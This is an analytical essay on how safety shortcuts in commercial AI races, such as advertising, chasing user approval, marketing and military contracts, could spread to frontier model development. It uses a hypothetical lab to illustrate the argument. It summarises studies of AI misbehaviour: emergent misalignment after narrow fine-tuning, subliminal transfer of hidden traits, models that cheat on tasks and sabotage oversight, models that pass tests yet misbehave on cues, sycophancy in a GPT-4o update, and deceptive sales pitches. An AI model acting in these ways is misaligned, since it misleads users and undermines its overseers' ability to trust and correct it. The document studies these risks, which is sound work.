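A company that gets used to skipping tests before each release might also skip them as it approaches AGI. The closest evidence in the experiment is that participants who chose Unsafe in the first round had 23 to 34 percent higher odds of choosing it later, depending on what else the analysis took into account. In the most complete version of the analysis, this result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

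Habit is only one explanation. Some people may be more willing to take shortcuts throughout the race, in which case their first choice reflects an existing tendency. If habit were strong, one unsafe choice should also make the next more likely, but in the main regressions, a participant's own previous choice hardly predicted the next one. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis, people who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again.

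A lab could carry shortcuts from one race to another by copying its rivals, even if it has formed no habit of taking them. The frontier labs face mostly the same rivals in the release race and the race to AGI, so a lab that expects a rival to keep dropping tests may keep dropping its own. If copying is the cause, the lab should resume testing soon after its rival does, whereas a habit would persist.

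The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because all the choices came from a single short race, with no longer race afterward. Researchers could test them by randomly assigning people to a hurried or a relaxed first race, then giving everyone a new rival and the same long race. If the people from the hurried race took more shortcuts in the long race than the others did, the habit would have carried over.

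## How a safety shortcut could pass from one race to another

Suppose that Larkfield skips a test so that its advertising chatbot comes out before a rival's. The skipped test makes Larkfield's frontier model less safe only if three premises hold:

- The advertising race rewards the shortcut, so that Larkfield would have run the test without the rival.
- The shortcut changes something that frontier development also uses.
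- Nothing offsets the change.

Any of these can fail. Larkfield might have skipped the test anyway to save money. The test might have covered only the software that places ads, which the frontier team never touches. Or the frontier team might notice the gap and run the test itself.

A safety shortcut could pass from one race to another if the two share a model, resources such as staff and chips, rivals, a reputation and the laws that go with it, or norms about what careful developers do. Extra care could spread in the same ways.

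### A shared model

Companies often build many products on one general-purpose model. An illustration with invented numbers shows how this can connect two races. Let s be the model's level of safety, from 0 to 1. If Larkfield had only the frontier race to consider, it would do best with a level of 0.6. For the advertising race alone, it would do best with 0.2. Suppose that missing either level costs the company the square of the distance, and that advertising matters w times as much as the frontier race. A single model for both then costs Larkfield

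(s − 0.6)² + w × (s − 0.2)²,

which is smallest when

s = (0.6 + 0.2w) / (1 + w).

If the two races matter equally (w = 1), Larkfield chooses 0.4, so the advertising race lowers the frontier model's safety by 0.2. If advertising matters a quarter as much, Larkfield chooses 0.52. A hospital product that does best at 0.9 and matters as much as the frontier race would instead raise the shared level to 0.75. If Larkfield used separate models, the frontier model would stay at 0.6 whatever happened in the other race.

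When the races matter equally, Larkfield loses 0.04 in each race by compromising at 0.4, or 0.08 in total. It will keep separate models if the second one costs less than that. A compromise loses more when the two preferred levels are further apart, so Larkfield is then more likely to separate the models. The strongest conflicts between races may therefore cause little spillover at companies that can afford separate models.

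Real companies also have options between using one model and building two, such as putting different filters around the same model or training a copy of it further for one product. If Larkfield leaves a filter off its advertising chatbot, the frontier model does not change. An application may also affect only some aspects of safety. For example, a defense ministry may want a model that refuses fewer requests, while safeguards against biological weapons can protect every product that uses the model.

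### What narrow training does to the rest of a model

Companies use fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to fit a general model to one job. It is not a safe way to separate two races, because it can change much more than the behavior the company wanted to change. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it argued that humanity should be wiped out, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, and urged users to give themselves electric shocks. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

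In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions for each. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not produce the effect. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each answer instead of an example to imitate, also produced the effect when the researchers gave high scores to wrong answers.

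Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding such a persona in a model before any narrow training. If fine-tuning mainly activates something already in the base model, the frontier team's work on that model partly determines how much damage a careless product team can do.

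Models differ greatly in how easily bad behavior spreads beyond the subject of their training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 narrow datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on questions about other subjects. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same questions had almost no effect, so the change depended on the answers being bad.

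Neither extreme is easy to interpret. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability rather than worse behavior. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left parts of it unchanged. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises broader doubts about the phenomenon. It also reports inducing misalignment, but with results that depended heavily on minor features of the training data, such as answer length.

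The main weakness of this evidence for the spillover argument is that the models were trained on thousands of deliberately harmful answers, whereas a company in a hurry is more likely to skip a test. Some of Wang and colleagues' other experiments come closer to ordinary carelessness. When they trained models on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. When they trained on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks to get a high score were not broadly misaligned, but they were more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. An experiment that trained models to compete for an audience is even closer to commercial practice, but it belongs with the evidence on marketing.

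Companies may be able to repair the damage with little data, but the repair may be less complete than it looks. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common remedies, including later training on good answers, and found that models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues. In *An Emergent Mirage*, repair also seemed almost immediate, but this was largely an effect of answer length. A short set of test questions can also miss the problem. Across the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the team's own scale.

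### When a tuned copy affects the next model

Fine-tuning a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged. If Larkfield damages the copy that runs its advertising chatbot, the frontier team can still start from the original. The shortcut stays in the advertising race unless something from the copy goes into training the next frontier model.

A shortcut could pass most directly if the frontier team adopts the product team's copy of the model as its new starting point, which it may do if the product team has improved the copy enough. A shortcut could also pass through customers' conversations and ratings. If the chatbot flatters its users and they rate it highly for it, a frontier model that learns from those ratings may learn to flatter too.

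A company can also train a new model on the copy's answers. Filtering out the bad answers does not always make this safe. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who instructed a model to favor a certain animal, such as the owl, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same original model on the numbers, and that copy also came to favor owls. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They also proved that when two models share a starting point, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the first, whatever its subject, moves the second toward the first. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that writes programming exercises for its successor and passes on its bias.

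According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), hidden traits transfer most consistently when both models come from the same original, although they can also transfer between different models if the training questions cover many subjects. A frontier model that Larkfield trains from scratch has a different starting point from last year's chatbot, so hidden traits are less likely to reach it than to reach an update of that chatbot. Openly harmful answers could still do damage because the new model can imitate them.

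Egan and colleagues propose a defense for companies that don't know which trait to look for. They train separate copies of the original model on several sets of a teacher's answers, then look for a change that appears in every copy to about the same degree. Removing that change suppressed the animal preferences with almost no loss of ability. The method assumes that the trait does not help with the tasks. Flattery might help a chatbot sell things, so the traits that an application race rewards could be among the hardest for this method to isolate.

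### Shared staff, computing power and money

Two races can affect each other even at a company that keeps their models completely separate, because the same people may work on both. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of the results. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

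At Larkfield, managers can see when a chatbot ships, but they cannot easily see how hard an engineer has looked for rare faults in the frontier model. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and finds chatbot work and frontier testing equally tiring. On a fixed salary, the engineer has no financial reason to favor either and may well divide the week as the managers ask. If Larkfield adds a bonus for every hour that brings the chatbot closer to release, an engineer who cares only about money will spend all 40 hours on the chatbot and stop testing the frontier model, even though nobody decided to reduce testing.

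Paying for tests as well would help only if Larkfield could measure their quality. A bonus for each completed test rewards quick, easy tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a state exam to improve the teacher's own performance rating. They conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonuses should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention, and that in some cases a fixed wage is best. Another remedy is to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs. If Larkfield has frontier testers who never work on products and whose pay doesn't depend on sales, a shortcut can't pass between races this way unless managers reassign them.

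Separate teams may still compete for chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, model development, customers and its own use. Anthropic also states that demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available. In such a company, giving more chips to a successful product leaves fewer for other uses.

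A fierce race for customers can make the frontier a little safer if it takes computing power from capability research, but a much smaller cut to safety research outweighs that benefit. The estimates below come from running Gan's takeoff model with different shares of computing power, assuming that every lab makes the same change. If serving customers takes ten of the 50 percentage points that go to capability research, the takeoff lasts about 19.3 months instead of 18 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72 percent. If it instead takes 2.5 points, half of the safety share, safety knowledge grows about 15 percent more slowly and the probability rises above 81 percent.

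In the paper on allocation, Gan also asks whether chips for additional safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking them from customers reduces service now, while taking them from capability research delays better models and the day when customers can have the chips that research no longer needs. The answer depends on how much of the lab's computing power could serve customers after that day. If the share is above 63.5 percent in Gan's baseline, the delay hurts customers so much that they should give up the chips now. Below that figure, capability research should contribute too.

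A lab that already spends most of its computing power on research loses less time by giving up some of that power. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking chips for safety research from capability research would sacrifice less than taking them from customers, even if customers could later use every chip that capability research freed. Such a lab can't easily claim that it must neglect safety research to keep its customers. However, these results describe what a regulator concerned with danger and customer service would choose, and a lab afraid of losing the frontier race may prefer to protect capability research.

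Money is easier to share between races than chips or testers, because a company can spend profits from one race on anything it needs in another. Larkfield could use chatbot profits to hire frontier testers or to pay for a larger training run, so higher sales alone are not evidence of spillover in either direction.

### Shared rivals

Companies that compete in several races can reward or punish each other in all of them. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which firms that compete in several markets find it easier to cooperate, for instance by keeping prices high. The same logic can apply to promises about safety.

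Suppose Larkfield and a rival promise each other a month of outside tests before every release, both for chatbots and for frontier models. If Larkfield broke the chatbot promise, it would gain 10 once but lose 16 in later benefits, because the rival would stop testing too. If it broke the frontier promise, it would gain 20 and lose 15. If the promises are independent, Larkfield keeps the first and breaks the second. If the rival would respond to any breach by abandoning both promises, Larkfield would gain at most 30 and lose 31, so it keeps both. Linking the promises protects the frontier promise because the net loss of 6 from breaking the chatbot promise is larger than the net gain of 5 from breaking the frontier one.

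If the two races were identical, linking them would make no difference. If breaking each promise gained Larkfield 20 and lost it 15, breaking both would gain it 40 and lose it 30, so it would still break them. Linking also fails if the prize in one race is far larger than anything at stake in the other. If breaking the frontier promise gained Larkfield 200, no threat about chatbots would stop it. Contact in application races is therefore most likely to support frontier safety when each new model brings a modest advantage, and least likely when companies expect the first AGI to decide everything.

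*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* (Spagnolo, 1999) examines firms whose payoff in one market depends on how they are doing in others, because of things like taxes, managers' pay or difficulty raising money. If Larkfield is short of cash, losing income in two races at once hurts it more than twice as much as losing income in one. A threat that covers both races can then work even if the races are identical.

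Studies of real markets support the basic idea. Fernández and Marín (1998), in *Market Power and Multimarket Contact*, found evidence that Spanish hotel firms competing in several places shift market power between those places, as Bernheim and Whinston had predicted. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* found that American airlines with few routes in common did not cooperate on fares, while those with many coordinated almost perfectly. More contact made a difference only for airlines that had little or a moderate amount of it. The leading AI labs already compete in chatbots, programming tools and sales to businesses, so one more shared market may change little.

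Safety tests, unlike fares, usually aren't public, so Larkfield might miss a broken promise or punish a rival that kept its promise. Linking the promises makes a false accusation more harmful, because it ends the tests in both races. Even a justified punishment can spread shortcuts if the punishment is to drop tests. Companies that cooperate easily can also work together to oppose safety rules.

### Shared reputation and law

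When customers and lawmakers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company can hurt all of them. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this in the American chemical industry. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 and followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before that disaster, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their market value. In the five years after it, an average accident cost them about 1.1 percent. Over the whole period, the companies responsible for the accidents lost an average of about 1.4 percent.

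A shared reputation weakens each company's own safety incentive. Suppose an accident with Larkfield's chatbot would cost Larkfield $100 million in sales and the rest of the industry $400 million, and that a $20 million test would make the accident ten percentage points less likely. The test would save the industry as a whole $50 million on average, but it would save Larkfield only $10 million, so Larkfield skips it. The other companies have a reason to make Larkfield run the test, since they would bear most of the loss.

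The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a trade association program that required members to inform local communities about risks and prepare for emergencies. After it began, the average accident caused only negligible losses for other companies. Barnett and King found that this was because accidents at member companies did less harm to the industry as a whole, which they attribute to better information. Earlier research had found that members did not reduce pollution any faster than other companies, though later estimates suggest that participating plants had fewer accidents. An industry can therefore repair its reputation without an equal improvement in safety. If AI companies did the same, an accident in one application would put less pressure on frontier developers.

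Psychologists have found that people generalize in a similar way about AI. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two experiments, the first with 720 people, in which participants learned that a chatbot or a human assistant had acted immorally. Learning of a chatbot's immoral act lowered their moral opinion of chatbots in general, and participants judged AIs more harshly than they judged humans. The experiments measured opinions, so they do not show whether people would stop buying other companies' products or demand new laws.

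Law can turn such opinions into incentives. Barnett and King note that the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste because it could not tell who had produced the waste. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, regulators approved no new nuclear plants for decades. If a scandal over an advertising chatbot led to a law on all general-purpose models, a shortcut in the advertising race would make frontier development safer. But if careful developers faced the same fees and suspicion as careless ones, they would have less to gain from being careful.

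A safety law that covers only applications can also make them less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one developer of a general-purpose model and several specialists who adapt it to particular fields. In an example with three fields, the products in two of them were less safe under a weak standard for the specialists alone than under no standard. This could happen if the general developer leaves safety work to the specialists once the law requires them to do some. Standards for both the developer and the specialists avoided the problem.

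### Shared norms

A norm is an expectation about what a responsible engineer or company does, and people may follow it even when it costs them money. If every chatbot maker drops a certain test, engineers may stop seeing it as necessary. Those who later join a frontier team could bring that attitude along, even if the team has plenty of time and no rival has changed its behavior. Norms can also affect court rulings, since courts often consider what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was careless.

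Strict norms could spread in the same way. A scientist from the drug industry, where companies must test a product in stages before selling it, might expect a frontier model to go through similar testing. But without penalties, such norms may do little for frontier safety once a large prize is at stake. In a study of Responsible Care, King and Lenox (2000) found that opportunism could overcome pressure to conform, even from a powerful industry body, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

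Norms are also the hardest of these connections to demonstrate. If a company's frontier team tests less after its chatbot team has done so, the frontier team may have adopted a new norm, but it may also have lost staff, copied a rival or responded to the same investors. If the norm has changed, the reduced testing should continue after these pressures ease.

### How to recognize each route

| What the races share | Effect on frontier safety | Observation that would reveal it |
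|---|---|---|
| Model | Moves toward the level that suits the application; no effect if the models are separate | A new frontier model behaves worse than an otherwise identical version trained without the product's data, answers or weights |
| Staff | Falls if the same people do both jobs and their rewards depend on the product | Frontier testers move to a product, or spend more hours on it, just after a rival's launch, while the frontier schedule stays the same |
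| Computing power | Falls if customers take chips from safety research; may rise if they take them from capability research | Records of chip use show which kind of research shrinks when demand for a product jumps |
| Money | Rises or falls, depending on how the company spends it | Budgets show whether extra product income goes to frontier safety or to larger training runs |
| Rivals | Rises if a strong promise in one race supports a weak one in another; falls if companies retaliate by dropping tests; no effect if the races are identical | A company changes its frontier tests after a rival keeps or breaks a promise about a product, though the rival's frontier work has not changed |
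| Reputation and law | Rises if an accident brings rules that reward care; falls if careful and careless companies suffer alike | After an accident with one company's product, customers, insurers or lawmakers change their treatment of other companies' frontier models |
| Norms | Moves toward the usual practice in applications | Engineers from hurried product teams test less than colleagues with the same time, pay and rivals, and continue to do so after the product race has eased |

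## Marketing and the competition for users

Businesses and political campaigns use AI to sell goods or win votes, usually with models that somebody else built. Unlike most businesses that market with AI, Larkfield also trains a frontier model. AI companies meanwhile compete for people to use their own assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT to please its users, it changes one of its own main models, while a shop that writes misleading ads with a downloaded model can affect frontier development only indirectly.

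### Training a model to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a model to win over an audience affects its honesty. Two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The researchers instructed the models to be truthful and keep to the source material.

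GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that came before it. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict all 20 people's comments. Afterwards, the larger GPT-4o checked the new messages for problems such as false product claims.

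In the summary of their paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, El and Zou report that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 percent more engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more encouragement of harmful behavior.

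No one in the experiments actually bought anything or voted. The sales figure means that the trained model's pitches beat the original model's in 56.3 percent of contests, where an even match would be 50 percent. The increases in harm are relative to starting rates below 8 percent, except for populist rhetoric, which GPT-4o found in about a quarter of the original models' campaign statements. A reader commenting on Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) complained of the "spurious precision" of a number like 188.6 percent, and the underlying counts are easier to judge.

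Two of the headline comparisons also combine results from different models or training methods. The 6.3 percent gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 percent rise in deception comes from Llama after text feedback. The 4.9 percent gain in votes comes from Llama, but the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation comes from Qwen. For each task, the table uses the trained model with the largest gain and shows how many of its own 1,024 messages GPT-4o flagged.

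| Task | Model and training | Contests won against the original model | Problem | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | False product claims | 23 | 25 |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | Disinformation | 52 | 66 |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | Disinformation | 17 | 49 |

The increase in sales could easily be due to chance, and the increase in elections might be too, but the social media increase is too large to be chance. El and Zou averaged three rounds of checks and found little variation, but this mainly shows that GPT-4o judges the same messages consistently. Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem, which is better evidence of a general tendency, although the 20 results are not independent.

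Some of the flagged messages were also fairly mild. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another wrote that a bombing in Pakistan had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. People checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 88.

Training on an audience's preferences often made these models less honest, but dishonesty was not always what made them more appealing. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's false product claims rose from about 9 to 15, but its pitches won only 50.1 percent of contests, so the extra falsehoods gained it almost nothing. After text feedback, Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57.

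A real audience might react differently. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so they could not look up the watch case, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, education, income and similar traits, most of the problems increased again, but GPT-4o-mini simulated that audience too. A replication by another team with real customers would be much stronger evidence.

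The models were also far smaller than frontier models. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how far bad behavior spreads after narrow training.

Even if real customers rewarded dishonest pitches, the experiment would not show any effect on frontier development, because El and Zou trained copies of Qwen and Llama and left the originals unchanged. Although the paper's subtitle includes the words "emergent misalignment", they looked for harm only in the kinds of message they had trained the models to write. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model that learns to oversell watch cases also becomes less honest about, for example, its own coding mistakes.

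El and Zou also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI rejected the job because it concerned elections. In this respect, a frontier developer restrained the marketing race, though a campaign could still download an open model and train it without asking anyone.

### How users' approval changed GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

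The company finished the release on Friday, April 25, and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, although each had looked beneficial by itself.

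An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's total reward for an answer is

(1 − v) × main reward + v × user approval,

where v is the weight on approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If v is 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. If one change to the training raises v to 0.4, the honest answer still wins, by 0.68 to 0.66. But if two such changes arrive together and raise v to 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A developer that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

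OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests of behavior looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and it used tests for faults such as deception mostly to track progress, not normally to block a release. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

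The episode is direct evidence that users' approval can make a frontier developer's model worse, but much weaker evidence that a race did so. OpenAI's account mentions no rival and no deadline, and a company without competitors would also want its customers to be happy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it did not drop one to save time. Its staff had discussed the risk, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process. Overruling the testers comes closer to a safety shortcut, since OpenAI could have delayed the update to investigate. Showing that competition caused the decision would require evidence that OpenAI would have waited if Google had been further behind.

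It is also unclear how far the damage could have spread. OpenAI still had the older version and could restore it. Flattery could have reached later models if OpenAI had trained them with the same mix of rewards or on the flattering conversations, but it did not report doing either.

OpenAI promised changes that could make later models safer. It said it would test for sycophancy before releases, treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics looked good, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. If the company applies these rules to its most capable models, a failure in the competition for users will have improved frontier safety. Sycophancy matters in those models too, because a model that tells its developers what they want to hear makes its own faults harder to find.

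OpenAI noticed this fault within days partly because so many people were talking to the model. A fault that users enjoy or can't see might take much longer to notice. For example, a person who becomes too emotionally dependent on a chatbot may keep giving it good ratings. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. The conflict is sharper for companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, because customers' attachment keeps them subscribing.

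### Advertising in chatbots

The competition for users is also a competition for money to pay for computing power. OpenAI is expanding ads in ChatGPT to help cover its AI costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company says that ads pay for the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT and let OpenAI keep improving their intelligence.

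According to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December 2025 and postponed work on advertising so that the company could improve ChatGPT, because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. Competition for users thus changed what a frontier developer worked on. PPC Land does not report that OpenAI stopped any safety work, but a company that can postpone one project this quickly could do the same to others.

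OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ad system, which was available in 89 countries, and 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

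OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It labels ads and shows them separately, and its rules for the February test kept them away from conversations about health or politics and from users it believed to be under 18. OpenAI uses people's conversations to choose the ads, but advertisers cannot read those conversations. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), a custom language model infers what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. If OpenAI trains that model separately from the one that writes the answers, pressure to sell more ads need not change the answers, just as Larkfield could protect its frontier model by using another one for advertising.

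The separation may not be complete, for two reasons. First, most ad campaigns on ChatGPT now use bids based on clicks or other results, so OpenAI earns more when people act on an ad. If it trains the ad system to get more clicks, it will be doing with real customers roughly what El and Zou did with simulated ones, though choosing an ad leaves less room for invention than writing one. Second, OpenAI plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The more an ad resembles the rest of a conversation, the harder it is to keep the two separate.

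The other reason is that ads make long conversations more profitable. ChatGPT ads initially cost $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Suppose Larkfield shows one ad at that price in each conversation and spends 2 cents per conversation on computing power. An extra conversation with a free user then earns Larkfield 4 cents, while one with a subscriber who pays a fixed fee costs it 2 cents, unless the conversation makes the subscriber more likely to renew. Ads therefore give Larkfield a stronger reason to train a chatbot that people find hard to leave, even if advertisers never influence its answers. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful, and nothing in its statements shows that it trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations. But the GPT-4o update shows that a company can do something like this by accident.

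Google has moved more slowly. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Some months later, Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told WIRED that Google was "not ruling them out" (Search Engine Land, *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*). Google was already showing ads in AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine. In late October it extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). That month the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

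In December 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build ads into Gemini. The job involved recognizing when someone in a conversation might want to buy something. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) reports that after the journalists asked about the job, Google renamed it director of app monetization but kept the duties. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that there is no launch date yet and that Google earns less from AI searches than from ordinary ones. The job listing places work on ads inside the laboratory that develops Google's frontier models, which makes it easier for the two projects to share staff and goals. The listing doesn't show that anyone has left safety work for advertising.

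Anthropic has promised not to show ads in Claude. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* said the company wanted Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". Anthropic left open the possibility of reconsidering its promise, according to eMarketer's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat*. The company still faces commercial pressure because it needs income to train its models, but it does not earn more by creating more space for ads in conversations.

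### When customers reward reliability

Competition for users can also make AI companies more careful. People who use an assistant for work want correct answers, and a company that gives them bad ones may lose them to a rival. eMarketer describes Anthropic's promise to keep its assistant ad-free as a way to compete. Anthropic advertised the promise during the Super Bowl, with an implied contrast to assistants that carry ads. OpenAI says it tracks users' trust as it adds ads and that strong results gave it the confidence to expand. If trust fell, the company would have a financial reason to hold back. Businesses that use AI to sell products face similar pressure. A shop that advertises a silicone watch case that doesn't exist may have to give refunds, and American law forbids deceptive sales practices.

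However, the evidence that customers reward reliability is weak. Anthropic's advertising shows only that the company expects trust to attract customers, and OpenAI has published its conclusion about trust without the measurements behind it. The GPT-4o episode is mixed evidence. People who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so a company that relied on their first reactions would have concluded that flattery attracts customers. But within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see from user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as it should.

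The protection customers provide also depends on what they can observe. They can notice a wrong answer, an intrusive ad or, after a while, constant praise. They are much less likely to notice that a model would help someone build a weapon or that it behaves well only in situations that look like tests. Askell and colleagues made the same point about complex models in general. Competition for users may therefore push a developer to fix everyday faults while giving it little reason to look for rarer and more dangerous ones. Customers who choose Claude for its lack of ads can check that it has none, but they learn nothing from this about how thoroughly Anthropic has tested it.

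## Military AI

Armed forces that buy AI from the frontier labs have more power over them than chatbot users do. The Pentagon can test a model itself, keep the results secret and try to cut a company off from other customers if it refuses the government's terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Each contract was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's ran for two years, so it brought in at most $100 million a year on average, about a tenth of what ads in ChatGPT were earning by August 2026. These contracts alone give a lab little reason to change how it builds its main models.

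### What armed forces race for

An army gains from AI if it can find targets, make plans and act on them sooner than its enemy. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense (the Trump administration says "secretary of war"), ordered seven AI projects in a memo (Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*). One project, Agent Network, would use AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Swarm Forge would pair elite units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI. Open Arsenal would turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years".

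None of these projects requires the Pentagon to build the world's most capable model. Hegseth expects private companies to do that and wants the armed forces to use the results faster than other countries do. Suppose a headquarters takes six hours to plan a strike and spends four of them waiting for data from another command. Sharing data faster could then save more time than any improvement in the model.

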